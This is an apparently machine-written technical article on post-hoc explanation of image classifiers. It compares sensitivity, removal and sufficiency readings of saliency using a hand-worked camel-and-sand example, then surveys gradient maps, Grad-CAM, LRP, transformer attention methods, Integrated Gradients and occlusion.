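# Post-hoc explanation of image classifiers, and whether simplified inputs reveal what a network's decision rests on

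## Image classifiers and what an explanation of their decisions should say

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as "camel" and "cow". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from examples and store them across millions of numbers that no one can read directly. A post-hoc explanation is an account of such a network's output, produced after training, for a network that was not designed to provide one. The most common kind is the saliency map, a heatmap over the picture whose bright areas are meant to mark the pixels that mattered for the answer. The map displays an attribution, which is a score for each pixel or region. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, write that saliency maps are popular partly because they work on networks already in use. A smaller family of methods simplifies the picture itself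 until little remains beyond what is needed to keep the network's answer the same.

It is not entirely clear what either kind of explanation should say. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, find no consensus on what saliency maps are for. Much of the confusion arises because the question people usually want them to answer, "what did the network base this on?", has at least four meanings.

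### From pixels to a class score

To a computer, a photograph is a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size, has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score per class. For ImageNet, the photograph collection that most of the field uses, that means 1,000 scores. The raw scores are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the network's answer. A formula called the softmax turns logits into probabilities:

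*p*(class *c*) = exp(*z*<sub>c</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>)

The network's class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With only two classes, if "camel" scores 10 and "cow" scores 5, the network gives "camel" a probability of 99.3%.

Training starts with random values for the network's internal numbers (the weights) and changes them bit by bit so that the correct labels for a large set of pictures (the training data) become more probable. The gradient gives the direction of each change. It lists how fast an output rises or falls as each number it depends on increases slightly. The same calculation can be done for pixels instead of weights, which shows how fast the camel score would change if one pixel became a little brighter.

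Most image classifiers are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network applies small filters across the image in successive layers, so that early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger shapes. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and updates the representation of each patch using all the others, with learned weights known as attention. Training rewards both kinds of network for correct labels, regardless of which pixels they used to reach them.

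### The camel and the sand

Camels in training photographs tend to stand on sand, so a network can classify most of them correctly from the ground alone. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports that deserts are overrepresented in the camel images of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. This is a standard example in the field. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) uses it to generate artificial data in which each animal appears on its usual ground 95 to 99% of the time and the ground gives a signal a hundred times as strong as the animal's.

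Sand used this way is a spurious feature, meaning that it occurs with the label in the training data but the task itself doesn't connect the two. Real networks learn such features. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) cites models that label a cow in the desert "camel", and *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) shows a classifier that labels a bird feeder with no bird "hummingbird". In extreme cases, according to *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026), accuracy stays high even when the object is completely removed from the picture, provided the test pictures have the same biases as the training pictures.

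A network that relies on an incidental feature of its training pictures can do worse when that feature is no longer linked to the class. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs after stamping a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. They scored the networks by AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, where 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.92 on pictures with the same imbalance and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

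Whether a feature counts as spurious depends partly on what people want from the classifier. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) observes that researchers often call a feature spurious when a model relies on it but the model's developer considers it irrelevant, and that they commonly treat foregrounds as relevant and backgrounds as irrelevant. This convention is unreliable for photographs of whole scenes, because a background such as sand can be a decent clue in a survey of desert wildlife but a bad one in a zoo.

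People can also easily overestimate how often backgrounds cause errors. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and attributed only 9.1% of its ImageNet errors to the background. Close to half of the errors were confusions between similar-looking classes. The 9.1% figure is only as reliable as their own explanation method, because they counted an error as background-driven when that method's heatmap highlighted the background. Their other experiment avoids this problem. They used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 classes on 20 different backgrounds, and CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 percentage points on average. Accuracy barely changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. The editing may have caused part of the drop, but the variation between classes suggests that CLIP relies heavily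 on the surroundings for some classes and not for many others. Accuracy over a whole dataset doesn't show whether the classification of a particular camel depended on its background.

### Four meanings of "based on"

An invented network, small enough to work out by hand, shows how far the answers can drift apart. It takes three readings from the camel photograph: *a*, the strength of the animal's outline; *g*, how bright and yellow the ground is; and *k*, how bright the sky is. Any ground looks brighter on a sunny day, so the network subtracts the sky reading from the ground reading to isolate the sand. Its camel score is

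*z* = 4 · min(*a*, 1) + 2 · (*g* − *k*)

where min(*a*, 1) means that the outline stops adding to the score once its reading reaches 1. In this photograph *a* = 3, *g* = 4 and *k* = 1, so *z* = 4 + 6 = 10. Suppose the cow score is always 5, so that the answer is "camel" whenever *z* exceeds 5. Suppose also that sunny days are equally common in pictures of both animals. Removing a part means setting its reading to 0, as if someone had painted it black.

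| Part | Gradient of the camel score | Camel score without the part | Camel score from the part alone | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0 | 6 | 4 | yes |
| Sand | 2 | 2 | 8 | yes, in this training data |
| Sky | −2 | 12 | −2 | none |

"Based on" can mean sensitivity, or how much the score would move if a pixel changed slightly. In the camel image, the gradient is the same for the sand and the sky and zero for the animal, because the animal's outline reading is so far above the ceiling that a slightly fainter hump would not change the score. A saliency map of this gradient would leave the camel dark.

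It can also mean which pixels change the score when they are removed. All three parts do. Removing the sand lowers the score by 8 points and changes the answer to "cow". Removing the animal lowers it by 4 without changing the answer, and removing the sky raises it by 2. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) define the effect of a visual cue this way, as the class logit for the original picture minus the logit for a matched picture without the cue. They note that a cue can have a large effect without changing the predicted label.

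Unlike sensitivity, removal requires choosing something to replace the removed part of the image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list zeros, the average input, a sample from the training data and a blurred copy among the usual replacements, and they conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions of this sort. The replacement can also produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data, and the network's behaviour on such an input may reveal little about its behaviour on ordinary photographs. This happens in the sky row of the table, since no camera produces sunlit sand under a black sky, and the score is 12 only because the black sky leaves no daylight for the network to subtract.

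An explanation based on sufficiency identifies pixels that are enough on their own to produce the classifier's answer. In this photograph, the smallest such part is an empty patch of desert. With everything but the sand black, the score is 8 and the answer is still "camel". The animal by itself scores 4, so the classifier answers "cow".

The remaining meaning concerns information about the true label. Probing the network cannot settle it, because it is a fact about the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) treats a feature as informative when it is statistically associated with the label. The animal is associated with the label, and so is the sand as long as camels continue to appear on it. The sky has no such association, but the network has to use it to interpret the sand correctly. The paper names lighting and weather as plausible real examples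 of such distractors, and researchers have long disagreed about whether an explanation should highlight them.

So the same photograph and network give four different answers, none of them a mistake: "sand and sky", "all three, sand most of all", "sand", and "animal and sand".

The disagreement also doesn't depend on the ceiling or the subtraction in the invented formula. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a function of four on-off features in which switching on a feature never lowers the score. With all four on, the score is 20. Switching off features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points respectively, so features 1 and 2 seem to be the important pair. But the score is only 1 with just those two on, and 7 with just features 2 and 3 on. Switching off features 3 and 4 together,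 which have the smallest effects individually, therefore lowers the score to 1, while switching off features 1 and 2 lowers it only to 6. A method that finds the best answer under one meaning can thus do badly under another, even when switching on a feature never lowers the score.

An explanation should specify which output it explains, as well as how the pixels relate to that output. Elisha and colleagues classify the questions people bring to saliency maps by whether they are plain ("why camel?") or contrastive ("why camel and not cow?"), and by whether they concern a single class or a group of classes ("why an animal?"). The choice of question affects whether the sand is relevant, because sand favours a camel over a cow but does nothing to separate a camel from an oryx, another desert animal. This taxonomy specifies which score, or which difference between scores, needs explaining, but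 not what it means for a pixel to matter to it, so it is independent of the four meanings. To test explanations, Elisha and colleagues black out the top-ranked pixels in steps of 10% and track the class probabilities, so all four of their new measures are measures of removal.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it matches what a person expects to see. A heatmap that highlights the camel is plausible, but for the invented network it would be unfaithful, both as an account of what the decision is sensitive to and as an account of what suffices for it. The patch of bare sand is the correct explanation for that network, even though it looks like a malfunction.

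Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its decision. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model arrived at it. This may be worse than having no explanation. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one, and that human ratings therefore measure plausibility. They do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, and would like researchers to measure how faithful explanations are.

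Saliency maps can become more plausible while the network's behaviour hardly improves. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted items of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. They then trained networks with an extra penalty that pushed the saliency maps towards the clothing. The maps' plausibility rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures with scrambled shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points. Showing the network pictures of the clothing alone during training raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, although it helped less against the colour cast, which covers the clothing too. To see what the networks relied on, the researchers compared accuracy on pictures with only the clothing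 against accuracy on pictures with only the shortcut, instead of using the maps. This amounts to a sufficiency test over a whole dataset. It requires knowing the shortcut in advance, which nobody does for ordinary photographs.

### Who wants an explanation, and of what

Developers want explanations so they can find and fix errors, such as a network that relies on sand to recognize camels and may miss one in a zoo. A doctor wants to know whether a diagnosis is based on diseased tissue or on something incidental, such as a marker on the X-ray film. Regulators want to know whether race or sex affects a decision, and in some areas the law already requires reasons. American lenders who refuse a loan must state the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues interpret both the regulation and its purpose as requiring lenders to give the actual reasons.

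Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can serve all three groups. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs can use sensitivity or removal. The doctor also needs to know whether the highlighted tissue carries information about the disease, which depends on the data and on medicine. Even if the regulator clearly finds that a hiring model responds to sex, the model may be using sex as a predictor, or it may be using it to cancel the influence of sex on some other input, as the invented network does with daylight.

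The same confusion arises in medicine. Nguyen and colleagues describe research on glaucoma in which saliency maps differed markedly from the regions that eye specialists had marked. This finding concerns the maps' plausibility. The maps may have misrepresented the network, or they may have correctly shown that it uses the wrong part of the eye, and a hospital would want to respond to these two problems in opposite ways.

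A simplified image is more practical to test than a heatmap because anyone can feed it back into the network and check whether the answer stays the same. A heatmap has to go through some further procedure before it yields a prediction. But an unchanged answer is most directly evidence of sufficiency, and a simplified image may itself be out-of-distribution. For the invented network, an image reduced to bare sand would correctly show what suffices but give no hint that the sky had any role. It is not yet clear whether an image reduced to what the network needs answers any of the four questions better than a saliency map does.

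## Importance as sensitivity, computed from gradients and backward passes

The simplest way to score pixels takes sensitivity literally and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but very close to a particular image *x*<sub>0</sub> it behaves almost as if it were:

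*S*(*x*) ≈ *w* · *x* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*x* at *x*<sub>0</sub>

*S* is the logit of the class in question, and *w* holds one number for each colour value of each pixel. The saliency map shows the largest absolute value among a pixel's three colours:

*M*<sub>ij</sub> = max<sub>c</sub> |*w*<sub>ijc</sub>|

A single backward pass produces the whole map by carrying derivatives from the class score back to the pixels. Taking the absolute value discards the gradient's sign, so in the invented camel network the sand (gradient 2) and the sky (gradient −2) are equally bright.

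Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, and they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in an ImageNet contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, which is respectable for a network trained without any boxes, though the winner's was 29.9%. But a map can score well in such a contest by highlighting the object, even if the network's decision rests on something else.

### Averaging out the speckle

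On real photographs, gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) consider two explanations in *SmoothGrad*. The network may depend on scattered pixels, in which case the speckle is faithful. Or the gradient may vary so sharply between nearly identical images that its value at any one of them means little. To illustrate the second, they gradually added noise too faint to see to a photograph and tracked the gradient of one pixel as they did so. The gradient changed considerably, even though the network classified every intermediate image correctly.

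Their remedy is to average the maps of many noisy copies:

*M̂*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>s</sub> *M*(*x* + noise<sub>s</sub>)

The noise comes from a normal distribution. *SmoothGrad* found that a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. Each score now measures average sensitivity in the neighbourhood of the image. Some of the noisy copies aren't valid images, because the noise pushes some pixel values out of range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the noise remaining in the maps to these copies.

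Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged the maps by eye. The averaged maps look better, but this shows only that they are plausible, not that they are faithful to the network. If the speckle reflected the network's actual sensitivity to individual pixels, averaging has hidden it.

SmoothGrad also does little about saturation, which makes the animal's gradient zero in the camel network. The outline reading is 3, and increases above 1 have no effect. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 takes the reading below 1 only about 2.3% of the time, so the animal's average gradient rises from 0 to about 0.09, still far below the sand's gradient of 2.

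### Grad-CAM and the last convolutional layer

Fine-grained gradient maps often look much the same whichever class they are meant to explain. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, gives nearly identical maps for the two animals. The paper's own method calculates importance at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. This layer outputs a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each recording how strongly one filter responded at each position. Filters in the last layers tend to respond to object parts, and the grids still preserve location.

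Grad-CAM first gives each feature map *A*<sup>k</sup> a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score *y* over the map's *Z* cells:

*α*<sub>k</sub> = (1/*Z*) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> ∂*y*/∂*A*<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

*L* = ReLU(Σ<sub>k</sub> *α*<sub>k</sub> *A*<sup>k</sup>), where ReLU(*v*) = max(*v*, 0)

An area of a Grad-CAM heatmap is bright when filters responded strongly there and a stronger response from the same filters would, on average, raise the class score. Some networks average each of their last feature maps and pass the results through a single linear layer to produce the class scores. In these networks, Grad-CAM's weights come from the linear layer, and the method reduces to class activation mapping, an older method that works only on such networks.

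Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224-pixel image, and its value can depend on pixels well outside the block. The ReLU also hides evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because they wanted only evidence in favour of the class, and the maps located objects less well without it. If the camel network had one feature map for sand and another for sky, the sky's weight would be negative and the sky would stay dark, even though the score depends on it. Saturation also remains a problem, because the animal's weight is zero if its contribution reaches a ceiling after the chosen layer.

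The reported gains are again mostly in locating objects. On one standard network, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM missed the object in 56.5% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from the plain gradient.

### Passing the score back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin at the output, where the relevance equals the class score, and hand it back one layer at a time under the constraint that the total stays the same:

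*S*(*x*) = … = Σ<sub>j</sub> *R*<sub>j</sub> (upper layer) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *R*<sub>i</sub> (lower layer) = … = Σ relevance of the pixels

Their basic rule gives each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed on the way up. If unit *i* has activation *x*<sub>i</sub> and a connection of weight *w*<sub>ij</sub> to unit *j*, and *z*<sub>j</sub> is the total input to *j*, then

*R*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> (*x*<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub> / *z*<sub>j</sub>) *R*<sub>j</sub>

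For the camel picture, the score of 10 is the sum of 4 from the animal, 8 from the sand and −2 from the sky, and these three numbers are also the relevances. The animal has a relevance of 4 despite its zero gradient because the rule is based on how much a unit contributed, not on the effect of a small change.

However, this depends on how the network is built. The calculation above treats the ceiling min(*a*, 1) as a single unit, but it could also be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − *a*), which has the same value for every input. With *a* = 3 the ReLU unit is off, so the animal's 4 points come from the constant 1 in the formula, and LRP assigns them all to that constant and none to the animal. The two networks give identical answers for every picture, but only the first network's map shows the camel.

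*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general version of this for the ε-rule, which adds a small number ε to the denominator so that relevances don't become huge when *z*<sub>j</sub> is close to zero. In a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, the ε-rule gives the same result as multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value, apart from the effect of ε. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same equivalence for linear layers and recommends the multiplication because it needs no denominator. So for many image classifiers this form of LRP is a gradient method, and it misses saturated features as the gradient does.

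Bach and colleagues also propose a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately, with weights *α* and *β* that add up to 1:

*R*<sub>i←j</sub> = *R*<sub>j</sub> (*α* · *z*<sub>ij</sub><sup>+</sup>/*z*<sub>j</sub><sup>+</sup> + *β* · *z*<sub>ij</sub><sup>−</sup>/*z*<sub>j</sub><sup>−</sup>)

The choice of weights can change the explanation completely. Suppose the rule divides the camel score of 10 among its three contributions of 4, 8 and −2. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, the animal gets 3.3, the sand 6.7 and the sky nothing. With *α* = *β* = ½, the sky gets 5, the largest share, even though it lowered the score. Both divisions add up to 10. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many solutions satisfy, and they note that satisfying them doesn't guarantee a meaningful result.

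### Gradients and attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer seems to offer a shortcut, because its attention weights already record how much each patch draws on every other patch. Each layer has several sets of these weights, or heads. The class scores come from an extra token, the class token, which gathers information from the patches. Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix *I* to account for the skip connections that carry each token forward unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

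rollout = (*I* + mean *A*<sup>(1)</sup>) · (*I* + mean *A*<sup>(2)</sup>) · … · (*I* + mean *A*<sup>(B)</sup>)

The row for the class token then serves as the map. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) points out that this formula doesn't include the class score, so "camel" and "cow" get the same map. Rollout also doesn't distinguish patches that raised the score from patches that lowered it. Attention is only one part of the computation, so a patch can receive a lot of attention without mattering for the class (*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, 2026).

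Chefer and colleagues replace the raw attention in each layer with a product of two quantities, the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights and an LRP relevance *R* for the same weights. They keep only the positive products:

*Ā*<sup>(b)</sup> = *I* + mean over heads of (∇*A*<sup>(b)</sup> ⊙ *R*<sup>(b)</sup>)<sup>+</sup>

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Multiplying the layers together as before gives a class-specific map. If the class token attends mostly to the sky, rollout makes the sky bright for every class. The new formula removes the sky from the camel map when the sky's relevance is positive and more attention to it would lower the camel score.

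LRP had to be modified to work on transformers. When a skip connection adds signals of 1,001 and −1,000 to get 1, the basic rule splits a relevance of 1 into relevances of 1,001 and −1,000, which add up to the right total but are useless individually. In attention layers, which multiply two signals, even the total can be wrong. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the two parts so that the total stays fixed and neither part's sum exceeds it.

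Later methods mostly change how gradients and attention are combined. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) argues that gradients should determine how relevance moves between patches, whereas many hybrids use them only to reweight heads. In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) give more weight to heads that have large gradients and concentrated attention, and use the data to set how much relevance travels along the skip connection. They report the best faithfulness scores among the methods they compared, with less than a fourteenth of the computation of the strongest competitors. These are reasonable engineering choices, but the definition of sensitivity doesn't require them. Concentrated attention, in particular, is a property of the head and doesn't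 directly measure the head's effect on the score.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted a method that would notice saturated features and also give the same map for any two networks that compute the same function. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image *x*′, usually black, and fades in the real image *x* along a straight line. It averages each pixel's gradient over the whole fade and multiplies the average by the change in the pixel:

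IG<sub>i</sub> = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub>) · ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*S*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*<sub>i</sub> d*t*

The camel network is simple enough to work through by hand. Its score is 4 · min(*a*, 1) + 2 · (*g* − *k*), where *a* = 3, *g* = 4 and *k* = 1 in the photograph. With a black baseline, all three readings start at 0, and after a fraction *t* of the fade they are 3*t*, 4*t* and *t*.

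The animal reading stays below its ceiling until *t* = 1/3, so its gradient is 4 for the first third of the fade and 0 for the rest, an average of 4/3. Multiplying this average by the reading's change of 3 gives the animal a credit of 4. The sand's gradient is 2 throughout and its reading changes by 4, so its credit is 8. The sky's credit is −2 · 1 = −2. The credits sum to 4 + 8 − 2 = 10, which is the difference between the scores of the photograph (10) and the black image (0).

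| Part | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Integrated Gradients, baseline *a* = 1, *g* = 2, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sand | 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Sky | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Change in score from the baseline | no baseline | 10 | 10 | 4 |

With the black baseline, each part's credit also equals the drop in the score when that part goes black. Integrated Gradients is computed from gradients, but its result is no longer a sensitivity. Ancona and colleagues distinguish local attributions, which describe the effect of tiny changes around the image, from global ones, which describe a feature's effect relative to a baseline. Integrated Gradients is global. Its credits match the effects of removal exactly here only because the camel network's score is a sum of separate contributions from each part. If the score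 were *x*<sub>1</sub> · *x*<sub>2</sub> and both features went from 0 to 1, each would get a credit of ½, although removing either one would lower the score by 1.

In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise users to check the total. Ten steps in the camel example would give the animal 3.6 and a total of 9.6, a shortfall of 0.4 that indicates the steps are too coarse. DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline, approximates the same quantity in one backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found the approximation good in most of their tests but poor in recurrent networks that multiply signals together.

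### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find a satisfactory experiment. When a test produced an odd result, they couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the altered test images, in the network or in the attribution method. So they listed properties that any good method should have:

- Completeness: the credits add up to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline.
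- Linearity: if a network's score is a weighted sum of two other networks' scores, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Zero credit for unused features (also "dummy" or "sensitivity (b)"): a pixel gets nothing if the function doesn't depend on it at all.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same credits.

Plain gradients fail completeness, and LRP fails implementation invariance, as the two versions of the camel network show. Integrated Gradients has all four properties.

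Each property is weaker than it may sound. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness makes the size and sign of a credit meaningful, because every credit is a portion of a known total. But a method that gave all 10 points to the sky would also be complete. Linearity is mainly attractive for ensembles, which combine the votes of several models; *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives this as its motivation. The zero-credit rule covers only pixels that the network never uses for any image, so it doesn't apply to the sky, which the network uses to correct for daylight. None of the axioms involves the labels or the training data, so they cannot stop credit from going to pixels that carry no information about the class.

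The axioms also don't single out one method. Citing a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, Sundararajan and colleagues state that the methods with all four properties are the path methods, which accumulate gradients along some route from the baseline to the image. To pick the straight line, they add a symmetry requirement that two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal credit. Methods that average over several paths can meet this requirement too, and they can give different results. For example, if the score is min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the entire point to *x*<sub>1</sub>, because it is the smaller value all along the straight line. Raising one feature at a time and averaging over both orders gives each feature half a point. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference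 for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

Because of this freedom, two explanations of the same prediction can disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two such explanations was below 0.5.

### Choosing a baseline and a path

The choice of baseline determines what the credits explain. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or random noise. A low score alone isn't enough, because a suitable invisible alteration can make a photograph of a microscope score near zero for "elephant", and the credits would then partly describe the alteration.

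With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black doesn't change during the fade, so it gets no credit however much the network depends on it. A black beetle on white paper would get none. Other baselines have the same problem with other colours. The last column of the table uses a baseline with a faint animal outline, somewhat duller ground and the same sky. The sky gets no credit because it doesn't change, and the animal gets none because its reading starts at the maximum and the gradient stays at zero throughout the fade. The credits are complete and correctly account for the 4 points between this baseline and the photograph, but they would probably mislead someone who wanted to know why the network answered "camel".

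The path raises a separate worry. Halfway between black and a photograph lies an unnaturally dark photograph, which may be out-of-distribution. Several recent methods therefore follow curved paths produced by image generators, in the hope that every intermediate picture looks natural. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, noticed that these methods change two things at once, since they also replace the black baseline with random noise matched to the image. They write any path from baseline *x*<sub>0</sub> to image *x*<sub>1</sub> as a straight line plus a deviation:

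*γ*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*x*<sub>0</sub> + *t* *x*<sub>1</sub> + *ξ*<sub>t</sub>, with *ξ*<sub>0</sub> = *ξ*<sub>1</sub> = 0

The total credit depends on *x*<sub>0</sub> but not on the path *ξ*. Changing *ξ* can only move credit between pixels, and only where pixels interact. In a purely additive network such as the camel one, every path therefore gives the same credits.

Some of the curved-path methods appeal to optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution (here noise) into another (here photographs) with the least total squared movement. Kavak and Wachinger prove that exact optimal-transport paths are straight, so that the method reduces to Integrated Gradients with a particular baseline. The reason is fairly intuitive. If *D* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>, the cost of a path is

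∫|*D* + *ξ*′<sub>t</sub>|² d*t* = |*D*|² + ∫|*ξ*′<sub>t</sub>|² d*t*

The cross term vanishes because the deviation starts and ends at zero. Any deviation therefore adds to the cost, so the path that minimizes the cost has none. Real generators only approximate optimal transport and produce curved paths, so whether the curves help has to be tested empirically.

Kavak and Wachinger tested two image generators with two classifiers and three collections of photographs, changing one component at a time. Straightening the paths of a diffusion model while keeping the endpoints improved the results significantly in 33 of 48 comparisons and worsened them in 3. For the other generator, whose paths were already straighter, straightening helped in 10 and hurt in 13. Shuffling the baselines, so that each photograph got the noise meant for another, helped in 33 of 96 comparisons and hurt in 7, so matching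 noise to image apparently contributed very little.

They then compared fifteen methods on nine metrics. Their own method, Expected Gaussian Integrated Gradients, needs no generator. It draws 16 images of random Gaussian noise, clips them to the valid pixel range, runs ordinary Integrated Gradients from each and averages the results. It came first on seven metrics and second on the other two. The table gives some of the averages.

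| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation between credits and score drops | Brightest pixel on the object | Similarity of maps for different classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Curved paths from the straighter generator | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.792 | 0.585 |
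| One random baseline, straight path | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
| Sixteen random baselines, straight paths | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.851 | 0.400 |
| Guided Grad-CAM (one classifier only) | 0.218 | 0.214 | −0.002 | 0.909 | 0.860 |

Deletion and insertion measure how the class probability changes as the top-ranked pixels are removed from the image or added back. The sixteen-baseline version uses sixteen times as many gradient steps as the single-path versions, but even one random baseline does much better than a black one with the same number of steps. Extra computation helped more when used for more baselines than for more paths. Sixteen baselines with straight paths did significantly better than sixteen varied paths from a single baseline in 40 of 48 comparisons, and worse in one.

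The ranking leaves out three methods that ran on only one of the two classifiers. One of them, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. It was better at pointing to the object, but its credits did not correlate with the drops in score, and its maps barely changed with the class.

The case against generated paths seems strong, because simpler methods did as well or better in controlled comparisons. It is less clear how faithful the winning method is. Three of the nine metrics check whether the map falls on the object, which tests plausibility. The five faithfulness metrics replace pixels with the dataset's average colour, so the classifier receives images unlike any photograph. These metrics may also favour the winner because Gaussian noise, unlike a black baseline, averages out to a mid-grey close to that colour. When random sets of pixels are removed, the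 best correlation between their credits and the actual drops in score is only about 0.21.

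## Importance as the effect of removal, from occlusion to Shapley values

A gradient describes how the score responds when a pixel changes slightly. Another way to measure importance is to remove part of the picture and see how much the score changes. This requires only the classifier's outputs, so it works even when the network's internals are private. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 explanation methods that rely on removal. They show that these methods differ only in what replaces the removed part, which output they track, and how they summarize the results of many removals. Most give each region a score, though some return a small set of regions instead.

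Let *D* be the set of *d* regions that make up the picture, and let *u*(*S*) be the class score when only the regions in the set *S* remain.

### Covering one region at a time

Occlusion is the simplest of these methods. In the version that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published in 2014, a grey patch slides across the picture while the program records the probability of the correct class. The credit of region *i* is the drop it causes:

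*a*<sub>i</sub> = *u*(*D*) − *u*(*D* without *i*)

With black in place of grey, the invented camel network gives 4 for the animal, 8 for the sand and −2 for the sky.

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replace the grey patch with samples of what might have been there. Their method, prediction difference analysis, fills each 10-by-10 patch ten times, averages the resulting class probabilities, and compares the average with the original on a logarithmic scale:

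WE = log<sub>2</sub> odds(*c* | whole picture) − log<sub>2</sub> odds(*c* | picture without the patch), where odds = *p*/(1 − *p*)

If removing a patch lowers the probability from 99% to 90%, the odds fall from 99 to 9, so the patch provides about 3.5 bits of evidence. The difference in probability is only 9 percentage points, which would make the same patch look minor.

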